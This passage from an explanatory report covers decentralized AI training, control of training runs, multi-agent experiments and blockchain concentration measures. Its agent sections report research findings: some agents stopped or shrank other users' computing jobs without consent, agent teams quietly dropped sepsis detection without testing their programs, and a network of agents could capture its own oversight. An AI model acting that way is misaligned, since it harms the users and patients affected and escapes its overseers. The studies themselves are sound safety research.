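Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time. A conventional system did useful work 58 percent of the time if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27 percent if it could not. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent. The 58 percent is a fairer comparison, since Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 on a system that could continue with fewer chips.

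The announcement also reports a real run in which Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Existing links between Google's facilities could provide this capacity without a special network.

### What each extra node costs

Training in isolation makes a node's work less useful to the others, and this effect grows with the number of nodes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of different sizes on a fixed amount of text and merging the nodes' work every 30 steps. The table gives the final loss, or prediction error, for three sizes.

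| Weights | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |

DiLoCo with one node outperformed data parallelism at every model size, even though it saves no communication, so the outer optimizer is useful by itself. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than data parallelism's for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest.

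Epoch AI interprets these results to mean that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in computation. If the same factor applied to every further eightfold increase, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as one cluster to reach the same quality. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight nodes, and Epoch AI itself calls it naive.

The factor also seems to shrink as models grow. If we assume that computation rises with the square of model size, interpolating between the published losses gives a factor of about 1.5 at 550 million weights and 1.4 at 2.4 billion. The difference between those two estimates isn't reliable, but its direction matches the losses in the table.

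The 2023 paper appears to contradict this, because perplexity improved as nodes were added, from 16.23 with one node to 15.02 with eight and 14.96 with 64. But each extra node also added computation and data, so 64 nodes used eight times as much of both as eight nodes did, for almost no improvement. Charles and colleagues held the total fixed, which is the better test for deciding whether to divide a given amount of computation among many sites.

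### Runs with one developer in charge

Large developers don't have to use DiLoCo, because they can pay for fast connections instead. Google used ordinary synchronized training for Gemini Ultra, the largest model in its first Gemini family. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites" but would not say how many. The distances between the sites are also unclear, according to Transformer. The sites in the Gemini 2.5 run were nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Google again used data parallelism.

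Synchronized training can also work over longer distances. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model on 3,072 chips in one data center, then did the same with about 1,500 chips in each of two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. The divided system ran at more than 96 percent of the original speed. NVIDIA was demonstrating its own software, and it measured speed, not the quality of a finished model.

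Developers have a growing incentive to divide training runs. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centers across regions. But developers disclose little about how they divide their largest runs, so the public record doesn't show which 2026 model was the largest trained across several sites.

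### Runs with many owners

Open networks depend on low-communication methods. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was an early large test of DiLoCo outside Google. It used up to 14 nodes with eight chips each. The nodes merged their updates every 100 steps and compressed each number in an update to 8 bits. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a node sends the 64 largest at 2 bits each and saves the remainder to add to later updates. Lidin and colleagues calculate that this makes an update more than 146 times smaller.

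The table compares the main pretraining runs (training from scratch on large amounts of text). The computation figures use the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. Lidin and colleagues tested the first three models themselves.

| Run | Weights and tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Communication | Quality |
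|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8.3 minutes after every 38 of training | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Larger changes sent first | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Continuous, mostly in the background | Close to a centrally trained reference |

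Covenant-72B spent about 94.5 percent of its time training, compared with about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, even though Covenant's model was seven times larger and its nodes merged their updates more often. Bandwidth was therefore a smaller obstacle in 2026 than it had been two years earlier.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that strangers can train a competent model together. It slightly outscored LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, on MMLU (67.1 to 65.6 percent) using a little over half as much computation, but it did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 to 84.3 percent). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Matching LLaMA-2-70B shows that the method works at this scale, but a good 2026 model would be a much harder standard.

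INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, below the 41.7 percent of the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, though it was trained on half as many tokens. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of computation. By that comparison, training over the internet did little harm. Consilience had shown no measurable learning on MMLU, but it is hard to attribute that to the network without a model trained centrally on the same data.

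Pluralis did make such a comparison, and Avraham and colleagues found that prediction error in the public run stayed close to that of a central reference run throughout. But for each unit of available computing power, the volunteers' machines processed only 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional cluster would have. In smaller tests with 1 billion weights, training still worked when some machines were ten times faster than others. It got worse when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in a merge, and recovered once the failing machines were removed.

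### What INTELLECT-2's quality can show

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-2, by applying reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at tasks, and a smaller set of training nodes used the scored attempts to update the weights. Epoch AI calls this run the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run up to December 2025.

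This kind of training suits slow connections because the nodes that generate attempts can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they keep working while new weights arrive. Prime Intellect also discarded groups of attempts that were all equally good or bad, since the model learns only from differences within a group. That meant generating more attempts for each training step, and the generating nodes used about four times as much computation as the training nodes.

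INTELLECT-2's quality is open to dispute because its training started from QwQ-32B, which was already a capable model. Most of a strong score would be due to QwQ-32B rather than to decentralized training. The fair measure is the improvement over QwQ-32B, preferably alongside a central run with the same tasks and amount of computation. If the improvement is small, the tasks or the scoring could be responsible just as easily as the network. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that hundreds of machines can supply one reinforcement learning run, but weak evidence about how good a model they can produce.

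Prime Intellect then trained at a larger scale with INTELLECT-3. It again used reinforcement learning in which slightly outdated weights could generate the attempts, but this time it ran everything centrally. Epoch AI sees the run as preparation for larger decentralized ones. The run also shows how easily a developer can move methods from a network of contributors back to a single cluster.

### The distance to the frontier

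In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet, in both model size and computation. The Pluralis run in May and June had more contributors but used about a nineteenth as much computation. Google's four-region model had a sixth as many weights as Covenant-72B, so the larger published demonstration of low-communication pretraining, at least in model size, comes from the open networks.

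That comparison makes the networks look better than they are, because Google's main models use other methods and far more chips. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as Grok 4. It also estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta data center has an effective speed of 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, the data center could do all the arithmetic in the Covenant run in less than half an hour.

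The training capacity of the largest data centers is also growing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the Atlanta site could perform 23 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Internet training has grown faster still, though from a tiny base. Epoch AI found that the largest runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and made two comparisons to estimate how large a network could become:

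- Folding@home, the protein-simulation project, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. An AI network of that size could perform a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar in scale to GPT-4's training.
- Bitcoin's miners have equipment and facilities worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site that draws about a gigawatt and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

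Mining chips can't train language models, so the Bitcoin comparison shows only what people might invest if contributing to AI training paid as well as mining, and nothing yet suggests that it does. Folding@home is a closer guide to what volunteers would contribute for little or no pay. Epoch AI concluded from these cases that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to keep up the recent rate of growth for three to six years. Internet training would be a serious rival to large data centers at the upper end of that range but well behind them at the lower end.

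### Who controlled each run

The next table shows who held each kind of control. For the runs with many owners, the last column is mostly an inference from how the run worked, because only an actual attempt to stop one could confirm it.

| Run | Owners of the machines | Who admitted them | Who merged the updates | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 | Google | Google | Google | Google |
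| Nemotron-4 340B test | Not disclosed | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Google's four-region run | Google | Google | Google's syncer | Google |
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved contributors | Prime Intellect, through a list of approved nodes | The nodes, jointly | Prime Intellect, by withdrawing approval |
| INTELLECT-2 | Contributors of more than 800 nodes | Prime Intellect's platform | The training nodes | Whoever ran the training nodes |
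| INTELLECT-3 | One cluster's owner | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect or the cluster's owner |
| Consilience | Approved contributors | Whoever kept the list of approved nodes | The nodes, jointly | Whoever kept the list |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 registered participants | Nobody; anyone with eight B200 chips could join | Each participant, using updates that a validator chose | The validator's operator, unless participants replaced it |
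| Pluralis-8B | Volunteers and Pluralis | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | The nodes at each stage, among themselves | Pluralis |

Nous Research built its Psyche network to be open to all, but Lidin and colleagues list the Consilience run on that network as limited to approved participants.

The number of participants in Covenant-72B is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities on the blockchain and call this the minimum number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. However, one owner could have held several identities, so the true number might be lower. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted updates from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20.

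Covenant-72B also separated selecting updates from averaging them, two tasks that a single server usually performs together. The validator chose which updates to include, and every participant then downloaded those updates and averaged them on its own machine. A participant who disagreed with the selection could compute a different average, but would then have been out of sync with the other participants, and the validator checked for this when choosing whose work to accept.

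Participants also relied on shared services. They uploaded their updates to Cloudflare's storage service and downloaded training text prepared for them in advance. Losing either service would have interrupted the run, though participants could presumably have moved to another storage provider.

### One algorithm for both kinds of control

Google's sites in the four-region run and the contributors to INTELLECT-1 each trained separately for a while, then sent the resulting changes to be merged. DiLoCo's formula includes each node's weights but not its owner, so the final model would be the same if a site changed owners during a run.

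A central server is not a reliable sign of who controls a run either. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, Google controlled all the nodes, but they averaged their updates among themselves without a server. Decoupled DiLoCo then introduced a central syncer to make training more resilient. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B both had many owners, but INTELLECT-1 had no averaging server, while Pluralis-8B depended on one company's machines.

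"Independent" is also misleading in this research. The learners in Decoupled DiLoCo are independent in that a broken chip in one doesn't stop the others. But they don't control whether they take part, what they train on or when they finish, and another Google program, Pathways, manages all of them. They can run on spare chips that Google lends to the run for a few hours and then takes back. In tests, adding such chips for part of a run shortened training by up to 38 percent. An open network handles machines joining and leaving in much the same way, but its contributors decide when to leave.

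The ability to change a run after it starts is better evidence of control. Partway through the Covenant run, participation was lower than planned, so the developers extended the training schedule. Later, when progress slowed, they reduced the step size for merging from 1 to 0.65. The participants owned all the machines and did the averaging, but the developers controlled the training settings.

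## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Once a model is trained, people can divide its work among many agents. Researchers use "decentralized" for several ways of doing this, and the differences between them affect who can prevent or correct a failure. Three arrangements need separate names:

- In a managed team, one owner runs several agents, and a coordinator divides the work among them.
- In a peer team, one owner runs several agents that settle the work among themselves.
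- Agents with separate owners act for different people or firms and meet over something they share, such as a calendar or a budget.

The background section listed five properties: where the machines are, who owns them, who coordinates, who holds the weights and who can stop the system. Replacing one agent with a managed team need not change any of them. A team of peers changes only who coordinates, since its owner can still stop every agent. Separate owners also divide the power to stop the system, because each can switch off only their own agent. But the machines and weights may still belong to one company, which serves the model to all the owners and can stop every agent. Separate owners usually have separate goals too, which is how Demazeau and Müller distinguished decentralized from distributed AI.

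### Planning for agents that see different things

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two rovers on a grid that have to meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and a rover that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. Someone has to work out each rover's instructions in advance.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved how hard it can be to plan for a group of agents. In their model, each agent makes its own observation at every step and then chooses an action. Together, the actions determine what happens next and the group's shared reward. A plan gives each agent an action for every sequence of observations it might make. The problem is to decide whether any plan earns at least a given expected reward.

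| Controllers | What they see | Complexity class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Everything | P-complete | Computing time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size |
| One | Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | Memory needs grow only as a fixed power, but known methods can take exponential time |
| Two or more | Each sees a different part | NEXP-complete | No method can keep the time to a fixed power, and the worst cases probably take more than exponential time |

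These results apply to tasks with fewer steps than the system has possible states. The last row holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole situation.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a large square grid with tiles that match their neighbors. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent chooses a tile for its square. The agents lose points if the squares are adjacent and the tiles don't match. A single controller would see both squares and could choose matching tiles. Two agents that can't communicate can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid. Naming a square on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes 20 bits, but the agreement has to cover more than a million squares, and each extra bit doubles the number of squares.

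The agents in the puzzle have the same goal, so the difficulty comes from their separate information, not from conflict. It does not depend on separate ownership either, since a company that owns both rovers has the same problem.

Some problems are easier than the worst case. If neither rover's moves affect what happens to the other or what it observes, and each knows its own position, a rover needs only its current position and the time to choose well, not its whole history. Goldman and Zilberstein found methods that quickly solve two useful classes of such problems. But they report that even finding an approximately optimal plan remains hard in general. Letting the agents send messages did not make the worst case easier for any class of problem they studied, although messages can still help the agents do better.

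The theorem is about finding the best possible plan, which agents built on language models do not try to do. It therefore can't be used to predict how much worse a team will perform than a single agent. It also doesn't show that harmful agents would fail to coordinate, because a plan can be far from optimal and still work.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The study's "decentralized" team is a peer team, in which every agent can message every other and the agents debate until they agree.

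| Structure | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error amplification in transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent (no messages; a program joins the outputs) | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized (peers debate) | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized (a coordinator directs and checks) | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid (a coordinator plus some peer messages) | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

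The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, so an amplification of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average failure rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for the independent team and about 1 for the other three. In the study's statistical model, which accounted for other features, error amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.66). The 17.2 figure is for agents that never communicate, so it is not evidence against peer teams.

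The type of task affected success rates much more than whether a team had a coordinator. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, a single agent succeeded 34.9 percent of the time, a team with a coordinator 63.1 percent and a peer team 60.9 percent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, a team with a coordinator 28.2 percent and a peer team 33.2 percent. The teams used much of their budget discussing tasks that one agent could finish in three steps. Teams also tended to add little when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

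### Why a managed team can be less safe than one agent

Kim and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, but a team can complete a task in an unsafe way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested for this in managed teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All nine agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the tests with five models.

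One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents could not meet both goals, so the test showed which one they gave up.

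With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't infer how safe a team will be from the model's capability or from the team's results on a different task.

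Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviors. By this measure, they account for 84 percent of the gap.

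On the news task, the same adjustment accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the three behaviors but did not assign them at random, so even the sepsis result does not show that the behaviors caused the gap. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the gap on the sepsis task, but it explains at most a small part of the gap on the news task.

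The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In some teams, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work. In others, one programmer became the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
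| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination of document and lead worked best, but on the news task it closed only about two-thirds of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. In a further test with teams writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1's proposals above the single agent's.

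Every programming team had a manager, so central coordination did not prevent the failure. The remedy that worked gave one agent responsibility for the whole result and the power to change it. A single owner can easily arrange this, but separate owners would first have to agree on whose agent may overrule the others.

These scores measure caution, not overall quality. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score on the sepsis task but a terrible cost score. Preferring the more cautious program is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but the experiment doesn't show that single agents always balance safety and cost better. The results may also not hold for models from other companies.

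### One agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users. They built 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for a shared resource, and ran them with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one version a single agent served all the users, while in another each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.

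| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%; 32% | 30%; 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92%; 93% | 81%; 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%; 74% | 71%; 65% |

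In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Agents failed in different ways in different settings. With the computing budget, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as groups grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents built on the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher in runs with such interference, so a good group score can hide bad treatment of individual users.

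The personal assistants' main problem was timing. In runs that ended in an order, the special request went to the agent placing the order at least 94 percent of the time, but it arrived before the agent ordered only 47 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model. More communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could always read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81 percent of the time when they could not message one another and 70 percent when they could.

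The single agent sees every request and also has no rival, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from serving separate users. In the code queue, when every Opus 5 agent knew the release manager's order of priority, the group did about as well without a lead as with one. With a lead, it reached 97 percent, above the single agent's 92. Much of the gap there probably came from the lack of an agreed priority order.

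The remedies that worked required different amounts of authority:

- A lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised groups of four and eight above the single agent on the computing budget, though not groups of sixteen. Users had to accept that the lead could put their jobs last, whether it controlled the jobs itself or only advised.
- In the clinic, better instructions raised success to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent. Someone had to give the same instructions to every patient's agent.
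- For group orders, the platform blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 73 percent succeeded with this check and 46 percent without it.

The checkout rule is the most promising for agents with separate owners, because the platform needs to control only its own checkout, not anyone's agent. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout achieved almost nothing.

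Groups of agents may be able to fix some failures without an authority to direct them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that all read the same record and had to choose which resource to request. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 completed jobs out of eight with a model called Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine the same number did not have this effect. The share of requests for the main resource was almost the same in both cases, so the gain came from better distribution within each group. Agents with separate owners could draw their own random numbers. But this would not help every model, since agents built on Haiku all requested the same resource whatever numbers they were given.

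### General ability from a network of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents instead of a single model. They call this "patchwork AGI". They reason that individual models have uneven skills, and that businesses will want cheaper specialists because using the most capable model for everything is expensive. Shared communication standards let these agents find one another and delegate work. The network could then do things that none of its members can do alone, perhaps without a coordinator and without anyone noticing when it reached general ability.

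They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes trends and a fourth assembles the results. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams did best on financial analysis. However, those teams mostly consisted of copies of one model with the same tools, so their success shows the value of working in parallel, not of combining different skills. In a small test of mixed teams on web research, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed peer teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

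The hypothesis also depends on single models remaining limited. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. General ability could still arise first in a network, but there is less reason to expect it when one model can do more of the work alone.

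Their safety argument does not depend on which comes first, because capable agents will interact either way. They propose a controlled market for agents, separated from the open internet, with many overlapping safeguards. The table sorts some of these safeguards by who would have to operate them.

| Safeguard | Who would have to operate it |
|---|---|
| Testing an agent and restricting what it can do | The agent's owner |
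| Deposits that an agent loses if it behaves badly | The parties to a contract, with a judge they both accept |
| Fees for filling a shared database with useless material | The database's operator |
| A central register linking each agent to its legal owner | An authority with which every agent must register |
| Limits on how capable a group of agents may become | An authority that can monitor and restrict every group |
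| A pause across the whole market | An authority whose orders every agent's system obeys |

Owners and platforms could adopt the safeguards in the first three rows without a general authority, though making them compulsory would require one. The last three need one from the start. Reputation scores also depend on the register, because without it an owner whose agent has a bad record could return under a new name, as in Douceur's attack.

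Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure" and warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture it. The proposal is best understood as a way to bring independent agents under a common authority, and it offers much less protection against agents that stay outside the market. Owners would have a reason to stay outside, since safety checks cost money and slow agents down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making safety certificates valuable enough to offset the expense and delay, but they have not tested this.

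They also argue that interactions between agents could be easier to regulate than the hidden workings of one powerful model. That may be true of fraud or a burst of trading, which leave records. But the failures in *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* were often omissions, such as not testing a program or not acting at all. An automatic brake triggered by unusually high activity would not detect a group in which nine out of ten agents did nothing.

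### From small simulations to open markets

Most of these experiments used between three and sixteen agents, and the clinic had at most 52. In an open market, thousands of agents might come and go, some of them built to cheat. Srinivasan and colleagues included no hostile agents, and the agents in *Worse Together* had competing requests but weren't told to sabotage one another. The experiments therefore can't show how agents would cope with fraud, false identities or organized collusion.

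The experiments also do not show how often failures would occur in practice. The researchers chose conflicting goals and scarce resources, so a 50 percent failure rate in one of these settings is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Real markets also have prices, contracts, reputations and courts, and owners who lose money can replace a bad agent. Those pressures might correct many of the failures, or they might reward agents that take other users' resources.

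Larger tests take a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 scenarios, and running each one once with separate Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Even a larger simulation would differ from an open market in who controls the agents. The researchers controlled every agent, including those that represented different users, so they could appoint a lead or rewrite all the agents' instructions whenever they wanted to test a remedy.

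## Measurements of who controls networks called decentralized

An open network, unlike the agent experiments, has no full record of who controls its parts, so researchers estimate control from public records of who holds coins, who does the work and where the machines are. Most of this research concerns blockchains because their records are public. It shows that a network with thousands of participants can depend on a few dozen or fewer, but the number varies a lot with what researchers count.

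### Two measures and a worked example

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties whose combined share passes a threshold for control. Suppose seven owners hold 30, 25, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent of a network's 1,000 machines. If control requires more than half of the machines, the coefficient is 2, because the two largest owners have 550. If it requires more than two-thirds, the coefficient is 3.

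The right threshold depends on the system. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026), a study of the blockchain Solana, uses two thresholds. Because of the 3f + 1 bound on lying nodes, parties with more than a third of the voting power can stop the network from reaching agreement. Parties with more than two-thirds control it outright.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the shares:

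30² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5² + 5² = 2,000

A single owner would score 10,000. Five equal owners would score 2,000, so by this measure the seven unequal owners are as concentrated as five equal ones. Some researchers write the shares as fractions, which turns 2,000 into 0.2.

The index reflects some changes in ownership that don't affect the coefficient. If the owner with 15 percent sold its 150 machines to 150 different people, the index would fall to about 1,777, but the coefficient for a majority would still be 2. Both measures require an accurate list of owners. If one company secretly owned the two largest holdings, the true coefficient would be 1 and the true index 3,500.

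In *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025) warn against another common measure, the Gini coefficient. It measures inequality, so a network with only one owner scores zero, the same as a perfectly equal one. They prefer Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of parties and with how evenly they share control. One owner scores 0 bits, two equal owners score 1 and four equal owners score 2. The seven owners in the example score about 2.5.

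Different parts of a network can also have different Nakamoto coefficients. Balaji Srinivasan, who helped devise the measure, proposed that a blockchain is only as decentralized as its least decentralized part, and *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023) builds on that rule. By the same rule, a training run with 330 contributors has a coefficient of 1 if a single firm controls who is admitted.

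### The longest record

Ju and colleagues tracked seven blockchain networks, including Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, over more than 15 years. They measured how evenly the work of producing blocks (batches of new transactions) was spread. Most of the networks became more decentralized, but Bitcoin has become more concentrated since late 2021.

Ju and colleagues counted the addresses that received the reward for each block. One person can hold many addresses, so they treat their results as upper limits on decentralization. But Bitcoin miners commonly combine their computing power in pools, and the method can understate decentralization because it usually counts each pool as one party. That is reasonable for deciding who controls the ledger today, because the pool's operator produces the blocks. However, the members own the machines and could leave if the operator abused its position.

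Tracing where validators send their earnings might reveal some hidden owners. Validators that pay into the same account may have the same owner, although the account could also belong to an exchange they all use. Aldridge (2026), in *Where Does Ethereum Validators' Money Go?*, notes that nearly all existing measures count who produces blocks and leave out where the earnings go.

Two of the seven networks, BNB and Ronin, have a governing body that decides who may produce blocks. Their entropy rose in steps as they admitted more validators, so their scores improved even though the governing body still chose the validators. An AI firm that approved more volunteers for its training run could raise its score in the same way.

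Ju and colleagues also measured ownership of the tokens used to vote on how blockchain-based financial applications are run. Entropy soon settled between 3 and 4.5 bits, the same as if about 8 to 23 holders had equal shares, whether the tokens had first gone to early users, founders or investors. Giving tokens away widely at the start therefore seems to do little for long-term decentralization.

For software, they counted each developer's changes to the programs that run a network. This work has become more concentrated since mid-2020 for Bitcoin and since 2022 for the other networks, and one developer has made most of the changes to Ronin's programs since mid-2022. These counts measure who writes the code but not how many participants run each program, which matters more for whether one bug could stop the network.

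### Votes, coins and countries on Solana

On Solana, validators run the machines that vote on each block. Delegators lend validators their coins, known as stake, and a validator's vote counts in proportion to the stake behind it. Sokoto and colleagues studied the network from December 2024 to March 2026.

| What they counted | Total | Needed to pass one third | Needed to pass two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
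| Validators | Fell from 1,397 to 775 | About 20 | About 80 |
| Delegator accounts | Rose from 450,000 to about 600,000 | 10 to 17 | 80 to 135 |
| Countries where validators are located | Not reported | Two by early 2026; on some dates, Germany alone | At most five |

The loss of 622 validators barely changed the number needed to block the network, because those that left had little stake. But that number grew from about 1.4 to 2.6 percent of all validators, so a chart of the percentage would make the network appear to be getting more decentralized while nearly half of its validators were leaving.

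A delegator account may belong to an exchange or a fund that lends out many customers' coins, so the second row shows who decides where the coins go, not who owns them. One owner can also have more than one account. Sokoto and colleagues found several accounts that each held almost exactly 5 million coins, which suggests someone had split a larger holding.

Some of the largest delegators are programs meant to make the network more decentralized. The Solana Foundation's program pays new validators' voting costs for a year and matches part of their stake. About 71 percent of the validators that left had once received this support and became unprofitable after losing it. The program adds validators to the network, but it also gives one foundation a lot of influence over which of them stay in operation.

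Germany's share of the stake rose from 10 to 30 percent, mostly because validators moved to data centers in Frankfurt, where connections to the rest of the network are faster. But Kiffer, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins*, found 66 percent of Solana's active internet addresses in North America and 30 percent in Europe. The studies cover different dates, and Kiffer and colleagues counted every machine equally, while Sokoto and colleagues weighted validators by stake. Stake is the better guide to which government could interrupt the voting.

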